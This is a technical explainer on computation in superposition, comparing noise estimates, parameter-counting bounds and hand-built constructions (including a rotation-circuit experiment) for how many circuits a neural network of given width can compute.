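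In the second layer, the host applies the idle circuits' weights to their overlap errors. If those weights neither amplify nor shrink what they receive, each idle circuit writes an error of about √(z/N) onto its neurons in the new layer. An active circuit picks up a fraction 1/N of the squared error of each idle circuit, and there are nearly T of them. The mean squared error is then

T · (1/N) · (z/N) = zT/N²,

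so the typical error is √(zT)/N. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this the *propagation error*. It is about √(T/N) times the overlap error in an idle circuit, and T/N is greater than 1 whenever the circuits outnumber the places for private ones.

The running example shows where this noise comes from. With three active circuits, about 220 idle neighbours each have an error of one sixth. In the next layer, any active circuit shares neurons with about 13% of them, or 29. Each contributes an error of 1/36 with a random sign. Since 29 random signs typically sum to about √29 in size, the total error is about √29/36, or 0.15, close to the 0.16 from the formula.

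### What keeps the noise from growing

If errors passed freely between all circuits, every layer would multiply them by √(T/N). This factor is 1.5 in the running example, so the errors would grow elevenfold over six layers.

The flat part of the ReLU prevents this. A host neuron that only idle circuits use should receive a total input of zero or less. If the circuits are built so that small errors don't push this input above zero, the neuron outputs exactly 0 and passes no error on. Then only neurons that an active circuit uses can pass errors on, and with three active circuits these are at most 7.2% of a block.

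An idle circuit therefore removes most of its old errors in each layer, and its error stays near √(z/N). An active circuit has to keep all its neurons open to compute, so it keeps its old errors and collects new ones from idle circuits. The table gives the largest term at each layer, with values for N = 250, T = 557 and z = 3.

| Layer | Idle circuit | Active circuit | Active circuit, example |
|---|---|---|---|
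| 0 (input) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | √(z/N) | √((z − 1)/N) | 0.09 |
| 2 | √(z/N) | √(zT)/N | 0.16 |
| 3 | √(z/N) | √(2zT)/N | 0.23 |
| 6 | √(z/N) | √(5zT)/N | 0.37 |

Idle circuits pass errors to each other, and these errors die out only if each layer multiplies them by a factor below 1. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate this factor as √(zT)/N, which is 0.16 here. Counting the open neurons directly gives an estimate of √(zST)/N, which is 0.40. Both are below 1, but the second is closer to 1 and increases with S.

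This explains why Linsefors expects each circuit to use only a small part of the host. Any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. If every circuit used most of the neurons, a single active circuit would let noise into most of the host.

Most neurons in a real network don't necessarily have to be silent, because pairs of neurons can remove noise while active. For example, two ReLU neurons can together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and also above 1, where both neurons are on. In GPT-2, an early language model, about 20% of the neurons in these layers are active at a time, far more than in the construction.

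### From noise to capacity

Suppose that a typical error of δ is acceptable after L layers. Setting √((L − 1)zT)/N equal to δ gives

T = δ²N²/((L − 1)z).

This exceeds N, the number of circuits that would fit if each had its own neurons, only if N is greater than (L − 1)z/δ². For an error of 0.1 and three active circuits, a two-layer host needs blocks of more than 300 neurons for sharing neurons to help, and a six-layer host needs more than 1,500. A comment on *Rotations in Superposition* reports that the construction works when T/N² is below 0.004, which allows more than N circuits only when N is above 250.

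The formula N²/z² comes from asking for more. It requires the error to be small in every active circuit on every input. There are C(T, z) possible sets of active circuits, with z circuits to read in each, so the number of readings is n = z·C(T, z). Linsefors and Bushnaq treat the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution. The largest of n such draws is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size, and ln n is roughly z ln T. The worst error is then of order

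√(z²T ln T)/N,

which gives T of order N²/z², apart from the logarithm. In the running example there are 86 million readings, and the worst error in the second layer is six times the typical one. That is about 0.99, as large as the signal itself.

For comparison, Linsefors and Bushnaq put the number of features that a layer can store at about e^(N/8z)/d. With three active circuits, doubling N from 250 to 500 multiplies this number by about 33,000, but it multiplies the number of circuits that the host can compute by only about four.

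### Which steps are heuristic

The capacity formula depends on several assumptions that nobody has proved for a general set of circuits. The errors from different circuits must be uncorrelated, which requires unrelated weights and a new assignment of neurons in every layer. The circuits' weights must not amplify errors much. The worst-case calculation also treats the errors on different inputs as independent draws. They are not strictly independent, because the host has one fixed assignment, but Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that different inputs share only a tiny part of their errors when z is much smaller than T.

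The assumption that idle circuits are unaffected by small errors causes the most trouble in practice. An idle circuit that rests at exactly zero needs a negative bias to absorb a small positive error. The construction has no biases, and simply adding them would not work because about 13 circuits use each neuron in the running example, and their combined biases would silence the neuron even for an active circuit. Linsefors and Bushnaq say the problem can be fixed without changing the general result.

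An earlier version by Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, from 2024, failed at the step from one layer to the next. It gave each circuit a random set of directions in the host's residual stream, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its output, so each circuit overlapped a little with every other. Its error estimate for a single layer was correct, and for hosts of equal width throughout it comes to √(zT)/N times a logarithmic factor. But the 2024 version assumed that the errors would stay this small in later layers, and with these embeddings they compound and soon exceed the signal. The 2025 version replaced the random directions with small sets of neurons, so that the ReLU could remove most of the noise. Both versions reach the same main conclusion, that the number of circuits grows with the number of weights in the host, not with the number of neurons.

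### A limit from counting parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit that holds for any construction. They consider a network with n neurons per layer that must compute m′ outputs, each the AND of two inputs (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0). The architecture is fixed, and the parameters determine which pairs of inputs the network combines and the order of the outputs.

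The proof treats the parameters as a message. A list of m′ pairs can appear in m′! different orders. To tell Bob one of these orders, Alice sends him the parameters of a network that produces it. Bob runs the network on m′ test inputs, each with one of the pairs switched on, and learns the order by seeing which output responds to each input. The parameters must therefore take at least log₂(m′!) bits for almost every order, since no code can reliably convey that much information in fewer bits. For large m′, this is about m′ log₂ m′ bits.

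A million ANDs in arbitrary order thus need about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, enough for one square layer of about 1,520 neurons.

The argument still works if the network gets a fraction ε of the test inputs wrong, as long as ε is below one half. As in an error-correcting code, Alice and Bob agree to use only orders that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of the test inputs, and Bob picks the order closest to what he observes. Enough orders remain for the bound to keep the form m′ log m′, with a smaller constant.

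To compute m′ outputs with a constant number of n × n layers and a constant number of bits per parameter, a network needs n to be at least of order √(m′ log m′). So n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n outputs. By contrast, order log m′ neurons can be enough to store m′ features if few are active at once. The bound on computation holds for any activation functions, but it is weaker if the outputs can come in any order. In that case, when errors are allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only that order m′ bits are necessary. Their proof requires that the network compute at most half of all possible pairs and make errors on less than an eighth of the inputs.

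They also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit. It starts by assigning each input feature a random set of about log m neurons, where m is the number of inputs. Averaging over a feature's neurons gives 1 if the feature is on and an error of order 1/log m if it is off, so a threshold of 1/2 recovers every input exactly. These are the same two steps as embedding and unembedding.

The simplest task is to rearrange the features in a given order. A single multiplication reads all m features, rearranges them and writes them onto their new neurons. The noise on each neuron is of order m log² m/n². If n is a large enough multiple of √m · log m, the noise is below 1/4, and a few ReLU steps then round every neuron's value to exactly 0 or 1. No error carries over to the next layer, so the network can repeat this process to any depth.

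For ANDs, each output gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to that set with weight 1. With a bias of −1, those neurons receive 1 if both inputs are on and at most 0 otherwise, apart from interference. Averaging over the set, writing the result onto new neurons and rounding removes the interference. This works when each input feeds few outputs. An input that feeds more than m′^(1/4) outputs instead gets its own set of neurons, which it reuses for all its partners.

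The whole construction takes order √m′ · log m′ neurons, which is within a factor of about √(log m′) of the lower bound. The paper's abstract gives a slightly smaller width, √(m′ log m′), but the proofs support the larger one. The construction handles two active inputs at a time. Allowing v active inputs adds a further factor of order v·2^v·log m, so the construction is practical only when very few inputs are active at once.

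The same counting applies to circuits. T circuits with arbitrary weights have Td² parameters per layer, and the host has D². If different weights always gave different functions, and all weights had the same precision, T could be at most about D²/d² = N². But Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to a network that must be able to compute any function in a large family. A particular function may need far fewer parameters. A rotation circuit has 16 weights per layer but only one free angle, so counting alone would allow many more than N² rotation circuits.

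### More ANDs than the limit allows

Computing the ANDs of all pairs of m inputs at once appears to break the limit. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a layer that does this and whose width grows only as a power of log m, if each input has its own coordinate in the layer's input.

The layer works as follows:

- Each neuron connects to each input with probability p = log² m/√n, where n is the number of neurons. Every connection has weight 1.
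- Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on.
- To read the AND of two particular inputs, the next layer averages all the neurons that connect to both.

For example, with 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each input connects to about 500 neurons, and any two inputs share about 25. If both inputs are on, all 25 shared neurons fire and their average output is at least 1. If only one of the two is on, along with a third input, only the shared neurons that also connect to the third input fire. These are about 5% of the 25, so the average is about 0.05. If two other inputs are on instead, a neuron must connect to all four inputs to fire, and the average falls to about 0.0025.

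Collisions between inputs are useful here, as in Valiant's neuroidal model, because the shared neurons do the computing. Only three-way and four-way collisions cause errors. The connection probability must fall as the layer's width n grows so that these larger collisions become rare, but no faster than about 1/√n, or some pairs of inputs would share no neurons.

The theorem guarantees an error below ε for every input with at most a fixed number of active features, at a width of order log⁸ m/ε². Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million inputs if the logarithm is to base 2. A million inputs form 500 billion pairs, so the layer would still have fewer neurons than outputs, but the formula isn't useful for estimating practical sizes.

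When the inputs are in superposition, the layer has to be much wider. The paper's theorem gives a width of about √m, while its abstract gives m^(2/3). A rough noise estimate for random feature directions supports the larger figure. Each neuron connects to about pm inputs, and the combined noise from one active feature is about √(pm/n). Since p is close to 1/√n, this is about √m/n^(3/4), which is small only if n is greater than m^(2/3). Even at this width, the layer computes about n³/2 ANDs, well above the limit of order n²/log n.

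The two results don't contradict each other. When a layer computes the AND of every pair, its parameters don't need to specify which ANDs to compute, so the counting argument doesn't apply. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every AND readable. The information about any particular pair is in the readout, which specifies which neurons to average. If the next layer needs a million particular ANDs, its weights must specify them, so the counting argument applies to that layer.

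### Error correction for deep logical circuits

Each layer that computes ANDs introduces some error, which the next layer would add to. Hänni and colleagues follow each such layer with a correction layer, which rounds features that should be 0 or 1 and writes them out again with less interference. This works for up to about n^1.5 features, where n is the network's width. The network can then imitate a logical circuit with about n^1.5 gates per layer, ignoring logarithms and a factor for sparsity, using twice the circuit's depth. Its output is correct for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

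According to Shi and colleagues, the paper only sketches this proof, with draft supporting material. The capacity is lower than the roughly n² of Adler and Shavit's construction, but the result covers circuits that can be active in more places at once.

Correction requires a clear gap between "on" and "off". Hänni and colleagues show that separating the two with a weighted sum isn't enough, because the gap could be arbitrarily small. In some cases, weighted sums can separate "on" from "off" for each of two features, but no single further layer makes their AND separable. Graded values leave no clear gap, so such a correction layer cannot stop errors from building up in circuits that use them.

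### One active circuit without any error

If only one circuit is active at a time, a host with room for N circuits can compute about N² circuits with no error. Gibson (2025), in *block structured computation in superposition*, divides the host's D neurons into N slots of d neurons, each large enough for one whole circuit. These slots differ from the blocks of the earlier construction, which hold one neuron position of every circuit.

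Each circuit corresponds to an ordered pair of slots, i and j. The host puts the circuit's input in slot i. The weights from slot i to slot j contain the circuit's first layer, and the weights from j to i contain its second. The activations alternate between the two slots until the last layer.

Slot i also connects to every other slot, since it belongs to many other pairs. To keep the signal from leaking into them, the host carries labels for i and j alongside the activations. The label for j produces a large negative bias on every slot except j, so the others output 0. The label for i supplies the circuit's own bias.

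Each of the N² ordered pairs has its own d × d table of weights between consecutive layers, and these tables use each of the D² connections between the slots exactly once. The labels take N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ extra neurons per layer, and loading and unloading take two extra layers. With d = 4 and N = 250, the host has 1,258 neurons per layer and computes 62,500 circuits, compared with 314 if each circuit had its own neurons.

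Gibson tested a similar construction with 16,384 random circuits of width 8. The network had 1,280 neurons because the test used a less compact form of the labels. It had only one layer of computation, which is enough to check the mechanism because the output has the same format as the input.

When D is large, counting parameters gives an upper bound of about N² · (1 + 1/d) · (L + 2)/L on the number of circuits in such a host. For circuits of width 4 with six layers, the bound is 1.67N², so the construction reaches 60% of it.

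Gibson prefers exact constructions because networks can greatly amplify small errors, which makes the constants hidden in noise estimates large and hard to calculate. A design that works perfectly most of the time and fails badly otherwise is easier to analyse.

The construction doesn't extend directly to two active circuits. Suppose one circuit moves from slot 1 to slot 2 while another moves from slot 3 to slot 4. Slots 2 and 4 are both open, so the signal in slot 1 also reaches slot 4 at full strength, through the weights of the idle circuit that is assigned to slots 1 and 4.

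A discussion under the same post, which also appears as *Ping pong computation in superposition*, raises a problem with the task. Each circuit's input may be encoded in its own way, so it could include a complete description of the circuit's weights. The host would then need only a general-purpose emulator that runs whatever circuit the input describes. T would have no limit, because the circuits' weights would be stored in the inputs rather than in the host's parameters. Possible remedies are to consider only circuits that are very deep compared with the host's width, or to allow each input only a label of about log T bits.

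### A shared cause or a shared form?

The table lists the capacities for a host or layer of a given width. It omits constants in every row and logarithms in the first and last rows.

| Task | Active at once | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer circuits with graded values | z | N²/z² circuits | noise estimate |
| Multi-layer circuits, one at a time | 1 | N² circuits | exact construction |
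| Any chosen list of ANDs | 2 | between n²/log² n and n²/log n outputs | construction and lower bound |
| Deep logical circuits | s | n^1.5/s³ gates per layer | proof sketch |

Bloom's formula and the bounds for disjunct codes don't include the idle circuits' weights, so they describe storage correctly but don't capture the limit on multi-layer circuits.

The Willshaw count includes those weights, and it gives the right power of N. The amount of interference is also similar. In the running example, three active circuits use 18 neurons in a block. Each connection from those neurons to the next layer carries the weights of TS²/N² = 0.32 circuits on average, so every neuron in the next layer receives about 18 × 0.32 = 5.8 contributions, nearly all of them from idle circuits. A Willshaw neuron would receive about 4.9 stray inputs, slightly fewer because a switch that two pairs share counts only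 once.

In a Willshaw memory, the stray inputs all have the same sign, which leads to the limit N²/(zS²). In the host, each stray input has a strength of only about 1/6 and a random sign, so 5.8 of them add up to about √5.8/6 = 0.40. Averaging over a circuit's six neurons divides this by √6 and gives 0.16, which matches the propagation error of Linsefors and Bushnaq. Random signs and averaging remove the factor S², so the limit for typical errors becomes N²/z.

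Adler and Shavit's rearranging network lies between the two. Its values are on or off, but it reads them by averaging, and all its weights are positive. Its noise of order m log² m/n² is the Willshaw expression TS²/N² with S = log m. So the Willshaw limit and the noise limit both arise because active signals pass through the weights of idle circuits on shared connections. Gibson's construction supports this explanation. When only one circuit is active, its signal never reaches an open neuron through another circuit's weights, and there is no noise even with N² circuits. At that number, the noise formula for randomly shared neurons predicts an error as large as the signal.

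The parameter-counting limit has the same form as the noise estimate, but for a different reason. It holds even without noise, and Gibson's noiseless host reaches it. It also depends on how much must be specified about each circuit. If all the circuits were rotations, counting would allow many more of them, but the noise estimate would stay the same as long as their weights were uncorrelated. The two limits nearly coincide for circuits with arbitrary weights because each such circuit needs d² of the host's D² weights. The packing bound also grows as N², but only because it requires that any two circuits share at most one neuron.

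The bound from counting parameters does not depend on how many circuits are active at once, so it cannot justify the factor 1/z² or even 1/z. Those factors come only from the noise in particular constructions, and a host with a more efficient way of sharing connections might avoid part of the loss.

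## Do the collision formulas predict the errors of a hand-built network?

*Rotations in Superposition* applies the noise estimate from *Circuits in Superposition 2* to a real network with hand-set weights. It appeared in December 2025, about six months after the estimate, according to *Comp-In-Sup*, a list of work on this subject on the forum LessWrong. The estimate matched the network's errors while they were small but was far too low once they grew. The network can also be used to test the formulas borrowed from group testing and sparse-code memories, which explain several of the failures.

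### The rotation circuits

The experimenters chose rotations only because they wanted simple circuits. They first tried plain rotations, but a plain rotation doesn't change the size of an error, so an idle circuit would pass on all the noise it received. They therefore made each rotation conditional on the on-indicator, α.

In each layer, a circuit rotates its two-dimensional vector by its own randomly chosen angle, adds 2α − 1 to both coordinates, applies a ReLU and subtracts α. Suppose the rotated vector is (−0.8, 0.6). If α = 1, the circuit adds 1 to get (0.2, 1.6). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so subtracting 1 restores (−0.8, 0.6). If α = 0, the circuit subtracts 1 from both coordinates, so the ReLU outputs zero for any vector of length up to 1.

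The on-indicator passes through the step function

new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

In an active circuit, the two on-indicator neurons have the values 1.5 and 0.5, and the other two hold the vector's coordinates, with 1 added to each. All four are zero in an idle circuit.

Every rotation circuit has the same four biases (−0.5, −1.5, −1 and −1), so the host can supply the negative biases that idle circuits need without silencing shared neurons. It applies each bias once per neuron, however many circuits share that neuron. The experimenters say rescaling would bring most other circuits into this form, but would require up to twice as many neurons per circuit if their biases differ in sign.

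The main run used the settings of the running example. Each circuit had six layers, including the input, and so five rotations. Each active circuit received a random vector of length 1 and an on-indicator of 1, and the others received zeros. For one active circuit, the experimenters ran the network 557 times, once for each circuit. For two and three, they ran it 55,700 times with random pairs or triples. The worst errors still fluctuated a little at that sample size.

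### How far the rotations got

The experimenters measured error as the distance between the vector they read out and the correct one. Always guessing the zero vector gives an error of 1, so a circuit with a larger error is useless. The table shows how many of the five rotations had an error below 1.

| Active circuits | Rotations with mean squared error below 1 | Rotations with every sampled error below 1 |
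|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

With three active circuits, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation for at least one input, but the average error was acceptable for three rotations.

To predict these errors, the experimenters adapted the earlier noise estimate to the rotation circuits. Let κ = 1/N − 1/(ST), which is 0.0037 here. It is the probability that two circuits share a neuron (about 13%), divided by S². The predicted mean squared error of an active circuit's vector after l rotations is

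9lκ(z − 1) + (l − 1)Tκ²(9z − 8).

The first term is the overlap error, and the second is the propagation error. For an idle circuit, the prediction is κz after every rotation. Part of the formula is a guess about the weights that all the circuits share. The experimenters checked this part on simple made-up weights. It fit well when the errors and S were small, but was off by up to 50% otherwise.

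For the running example, the formula gives these values.

| Rotation | 1 active | 2 active | 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

All of these predicted errors are below 1, so the average circuit should have beaten the baseline throughout. In the experiment, the mean squared error reached 1 by the fourth rotation with two or three active circuits, and by the fifth with one. For the fifth rotation with one active circuit, the formula predicts 0.03, which is more than 30 times too low.

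The experimenters report that the predictions were good for the first layer with one active circuit. With more active circuits or more layers, the measured errors were often larger than predicted and grew faster than the formula's linear rate. The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that only idle circuits use. In many settings noise did switch on such neurons, and each one let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. The experimenters call this a "seizure". It began in the on-indicators of idle circuits, then spread to the vectors and finally to the on-indicators of active circuits.

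The running example has a T/N² of about 0.009, more than twice the 0.004 below which Linda Linsefors reported that the construction works.

### What the group testing guarantee misses

No two circuits share more than one neuron in a block, so the code is disjunct for up to five active circuits. In this experiment, a network that checked whether all six of a circuit's neurons were on would never mistake an idle circuit for an active one. For this report, we calculated the estimates below from the published weights to see why that guarantee did not help.

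In the first layer, the on-indicator neurons behave exactly like the bits of a Bloom filter. An active circuit sends 2 to each of its neurons, and the step function turns that into 1. If two active circuits share a neuron, it receives 4, and the step function still gives 1. An active circuit's on-indicator is therefore exactly 1 after the first layer, however much the circuits overlap, as the experimenters' calculation predicts.

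The difference arises because the next layer averages these bits over a circuit's six neurons and removes only values up to 0.25. One active neighbour raises an idle circuit's average to 0.17, which is removed, but two on different neurons raise it to 0.33, which gets through.

When two circuits are active, each of the other 555 shares a neuron with both of them with probability 0.133², so about ten do. In about a sixth of these cases, both active circuits use the same neuron of the idle circuit, which counts only once, so about eight on-indicators exceed 0.25. When three circuits are active, about 23 on-indicators exceed it. The partial-coverage formula predicted 34 for a random assignment, so limiting each pair of circuits to one shared neuron prevents about a third of these errors.

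The same kind of count works better for the rotating vector if it includes the actual signals. Two active circuits that share a neuron each add their rotated coordinate plus 2 to its input, but the neuron subtracts the bias of 1 only once, so its value is too high by the other circuit's coordinate plus 2. Averaged over six neurons, this shifts the vector by (r + (2, 2))/6, where r is the other circuit's rotated vector. Since r has length 1, the error is at most (1 + 2√2)/6, or about 0.64.

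With two active circuits, the first rotation therefore cannot do worse than the baseline. With three, a circuit that overlaps with both of the others can have an error of up to 1.28. At least one circuit should have an error above 1 on roughly one input in 45, or about 1,200 of the 55,700 sampled inputs. Both predictions agree with the experiment, in which every circuit passed the first rotation with two active circuits, but not all did with three.

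Two active circuits can also overlap again in the second layer. If the two errors point in similar directions, they can add up to more than 1, which fits the failure on the second rotation. A formula that assumed every signal had size 1 would have predicted a largest first-rotation error of only 2/6 with three active circuits. The collision count is right, but it predicts failures only when combined with the size of the signals the circuits send.

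### Why one active circuit also fails

Some circuits failed by the third rotation even when only one circuit was active. Overlap between active circuits cannot explain these errors, because no idle circuit then has two active neighbours. Counting neighbours also does not fully explain the runaway growth in errors with two active circuits. The step function reduces an on-indicator of 0.33 to 0.17 and then to 0, so an isolated error of that size would disappear within two layers.

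However, the threshold acts on host neurons, and each host neuron adds up the inputs of about 13 circuits. An active circuit has about 74 idle neighbours, each with an on-indicator of 1/6. On average, 1.8 of these neighbours use any given neuron in the next layer. Some neurons serve four or five of them and receive a total well above 0.25, even though a single contribution would be harmless. The construction balances the weights so that the average contribution is zero, but the totals still vary from neuron to neuron.

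In the comparison with a Willshaw memory, this variation was about 0.40 per neuron with three active circuits. Each neuron that is on adds about T/N² to the squared noise of every neuron in the next layer, so with zS neurons on, the typical noise per neuron is √(zST)/N. For the running example, this is 0.23 with one active circuit and 0.33 with two, and the threshold is 0.25. If the noise is roughly normal, about 14% of the idle on-indicator neurons switch on in the second layer even with one active circuit.

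The usual estimate doesn't account for this because it first averages the noise over six neurons, which reduces it from 0.23 to a seemingly safe 0.09. The network applies the ReLU before averaging.

Neurons that switch on by mistake add noise to the next layer in the same way, so the estimate can be repeated layer by layer. The table gives the stray output of the on-indicators, in units of one fully active neuron. It weights each neuron by the square of its output, which determines how much noise the neuron adds. The calculation assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the on-indicators of the active circuits are intact.

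| Layer | 1 active (6 correct neurons) | 2 active (12 correct) | 3 active (18 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 37 |
| 4 | 14 | 39 | 48 |
| 5 | 22 | 47 | 52 |

With one active circuit, the stray output overtakes the correct output in the third layer. With two, it nearly equals the correct output in the second layer, and with three it is larger there. If the same host held only 250 circuits (T/N² = 0.004), the stray output with one active circuit would level off at about half a neuron. This agrees with Linsefors's observation that the construction works when T/N² is below about 0.004, and it explains why T/N² is the relevant quantity.

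The calculation still underestimates the error. This stray output would pass through the weights from on-indicators to vectors and raise the mean squared error with one active circuit to about 0.3 by the fifth rotation. That is ten times the experimenters' prediction, but the measured error was at least 1. The experiment also had vector neurons that switched on by mistake and active circuits whose own on-indicators failed, which the calculation leaves out.

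Different formulas account for different parts of the failure. When two or three circuits are active, the overlap between them predicts the first individual failures. The noise per neuron, compared with the threshold, predicts when the cascade starts. After that, the experimenters' linear formula no longer applies, and only an estimate that includes feedback gives even roughly the right growth. Bloom's formula and the disjunct guarantee are correct about full coverage, but the network fails long before full coverage occurs.

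### Possible remedies

The experimenters think that active error correction, meaning extra layers that only clean up noise, might keep the computation stable for many more layers, but they doubt that it would make room for many more circuits. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues writes each feature onto a small random set of neurons with random signs. A staircase function then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number, which removes any noise below 1/3.

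Rounding layers double the depth and also need extra width. A staircase from −2 to 2 takes eight ReLU neurons, so a layer of 1,000 neurons would have only 125 staircases. The proof is about very wide networks, where this constant factor doesn't matter, but in a host network of this size it would cancel the gain from sharing. Rounding also can't repair the rotating vectors unless the circuits are restricted to a fixed set of angles.

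Another remedy is to store the on-indicators in their own part of the host and copy them unchanged from layer to layer. Copying doesn't mix the circuits' signals again, so on-indicator errors would not build up. The on-indicators now use 500 neurons. By Vompa's bound for random directions, 279 would be enough to read them to within 1/2 for nearly every set of three active circuits. But each vector neuron would still add up the reading errors of about 13 circuits, so the error in each reading would have to be smaller than 1/2.

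The experimenters chose not to do this because it works only if the same circuits stay active throughout, and they expect early layers of a realistic network to determine which circuits the later layers use. They did try a version better suited to rotations, and report that the results looked similar overall, with a smaller average error.

A comment under *Ping pong computation in superposition* suggests using a Bloom filter to pass on the set of active features in a related task. For the rotation circuits, a filter of about 83 neurons would be enough, but checking whether all of a circuit's neurons in the filter are active takes a separate ReLU neuron for each circuit. The host would need 557 extra neurons in every layer that used the indicators. Linsefors rejected a similar proposal to give each circuit its own indicator neuron, because a network in superposition has fewer neurons than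 circuits.

Giving each circuit more indicator neurons has a similar problem. If each circuit had six indicator neurons instead of four, each block would shrink from 250 neurons to about 167, and T/N² would rise from 0.009 to 0.020.

Raising the redundancy S reduces some errors and increases others. With ten host neurons per circuit neuron, which the line codes allow for 557 circuits, two active neighbours would raise an idle on-indicator to only 0.2. The largest first-rotation error with three active circuits would fall from 1.28 to 0.77, so every circuit would pass. But each active circuit would switch on more neurons, and the noise per neuron with one active circuit would rise from 0.23 to 0.30, so the cascade would start sooner.

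Linsefors expects the false activations to be avoidable if the host, the number of circuits and S are all large enough. Widening the host without adding circuits does reduce the noise. Doubling the width of the running example from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons per layer would halve the noise per neuron. But a host that wide could give 500 circuits their own neurons, so sharing neurons would add only 57 circuits.

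## How should connection density scale with width?

As a block widens, each circuit could use a fixed share of the neurons, so that S grows in proportion to N, or a fixed number, so that its share shrinks. The formulas give different answers about which is better. For three active circuits in a block of 25,000 neurons, the optimum they give ranges from about a dozen neurons per circuit to more than 6,000, mainly because some formulas cover only detection, while others also account for the weights of idle circuits.

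### Detection favours a constant fraction

A Bloom filter works best when half the block is on, which happens at a connection density S/N of ln 2/z, or about 0.69/z, where z is the number of active circuits. Random disjunct codes work best at a density of 1/(z + 1). For three active circuits, these densities are 23% and 25%. Neither depends on N, because a neuron's chance of ruling out an idle circuit depends only on the density and on z.

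Both rules assume a readout that checks whether all of a circuit's neurons are on. If the readout instead compares their average with a threshold θ, the best density is much lower. Since the fill f is about 1 − e^(−zS/N), S is about −(N/z) ln(1 − f). Putting this into the earlier bound for partial coverage gives

misfire rate ≤ e^(−c·N/z), where c = −ln(1 − f) · {θ ln(θ/f) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − f)]}.

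The first factor grows with the fill, because a fuller block means more neurons per circuit. The second shrinks to zero as the fill approaches θ. The table, which is a new calculation rather than a published result, shows where their product is largest.

| Threshold θ | Best fill | Best density S/N | c | Extra neurons per block that double T (z = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69/z | 0.48 | 4 |
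| 1/2 | 13% | 0.14/z | 0.055 | 38 |
| 1/4 | 6% | 0.059/z | 0.012 | 180 |

The number of circuits can still grow exponentially with width at θ = 1/4, the threshold of the rotation circuits, but about 40 times more slowly. The best density for three active circuits at this threshold is 2.0%, a little below the 2.4% of the running example.

In a block of only 250 neurons, however, redundancy makes misfires more common. With five neurons per circuit, 3.1% of idle circuits misfire, compared with 1.2% with one. In a block of 2,500, the best density gives 49 neurons per circuit, and about 0.0003% of idle circuits misfire, compared with 0.12% with one neuron per circuit.

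### Stored weights and limited overlap

In sparse-code memories, pattern density must fall as width grows, because patterns that use a fixed fraction of the neurons soon fill the grid of connections. The best pattern size is about log₂ N neurons, which gives a density of about log₂ N/N, or 3.2% at N = 250 and 0.06% at N = 25,000.

If two circuits may share at most one neuron, S can be at most about N/√T, so the density can be at most about 1/√T. What happens as the block widens then depends on how many circuits the host gains:

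- If it keeps the same 557 circuits, the density can stay at about 4%.
- If T grows in proportion to N, the largest density falls as 1/√N.
- If T grows as N², S can't grow at all.

In a comment on *Rotations in Superposition*, Linda Linsefors expects this limit on S to stop being a problem in very wide hosts. That is true only if T grows more slowly than N².

Hänni and colleagues use an intermediate density, log² m/√n, in their layer of n neurons that computes the AND of every pair of m inputs. This rule applies only to wide layers. With a thousand inputs and natural logarithms, the density would exceed 1 in any layer with fewer than about 2,300 neurons.

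### How redundancy affects noise

Spreading a circuit over more neurons hardly changes its typical error, because the mean squared overlap error of an idle circuit is about z/N for any S. *Rotations in Superposition* gives a more precise estimate, z(1/N − 1/(ST)), which rises slightly with S. With one active circuit in the running example, this estimate is 0.0034 at S = 3, 0.0037 at S = 6 and 0.0038 at S = 10.

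Redundancy does reduce an idle circuit's worst overlap error, which is about z/S. Keeping that error at or below θ takes at least z/θ neurons per circuit, which is 12 for three active circuits and a threshold of 1/4.

The upper limit on S comes from noise that passes through open neurons, the ones that active circuits use. Suppose each idle circuit has a mean squared error of e². About TS/N idle circuits write their errors onto each neuron of the next layer, which gives that neuron a noise variance of TSe²/N. Only a fraction zS/N of the neurons are open and pass the noise on. An idle circuit then averages its S neurons, which divides the variance by S. From one layer to the next, the mean squared error that idle circuits pass to one another therefore changes by a factor of about

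(TS/N) · (zS/N) · (1/S) = zST/N².

This *noise gain* is 0.16 in the running example. It is below 1, so that the noise dies out, as long as

S < N²/(zT),

which is 37 in the running example.

Near the capacity of a multi-layer host, this limit becomes logarithmic in T. If the worst error may be as large as the signal, the earlier noise estimate gives a capacity of about N²/(2z² ln T) circuits. Substituting this for T gives S < 2z ln T. The running example is almost exactly at this capacity, and its 2z ln T is 38, close to the direct limit of 37. An S of order z log T therefore follows only as an upper limit. Since ln T is roughly 2 ln N near capacity, the limit grows with width the same way pattern size does in a sparse-code memory.

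This limit is still too generous, because it assumes that neurons used only by idle circuits stay off. The typical noise on a single neuron is √(zST)/N, the square root of the noise gain. In the running example with three active circuits, it is 0.40, well above the threshold of 0.25. In the same discussion of *Rotations in Superposition*, Linsefors favours a larger S because the noise is then made up of more, smaller contributions. That helps with the worst overlaps, but the noise on each neuron still grows as √S, because more idle circuits add their errors to it.

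If the noise is roughly normal, nearly all the idle neurons in a block stay off when the threshold τ is at least √(2 ln N) times the typical noise. This requires

S < τ²N²/(2zT ln N).

At any fixed fraction of the capacity, the logarithms of T and N nearly cancel, and the limit on S becomes a multiple of z that doesn't grow with width.

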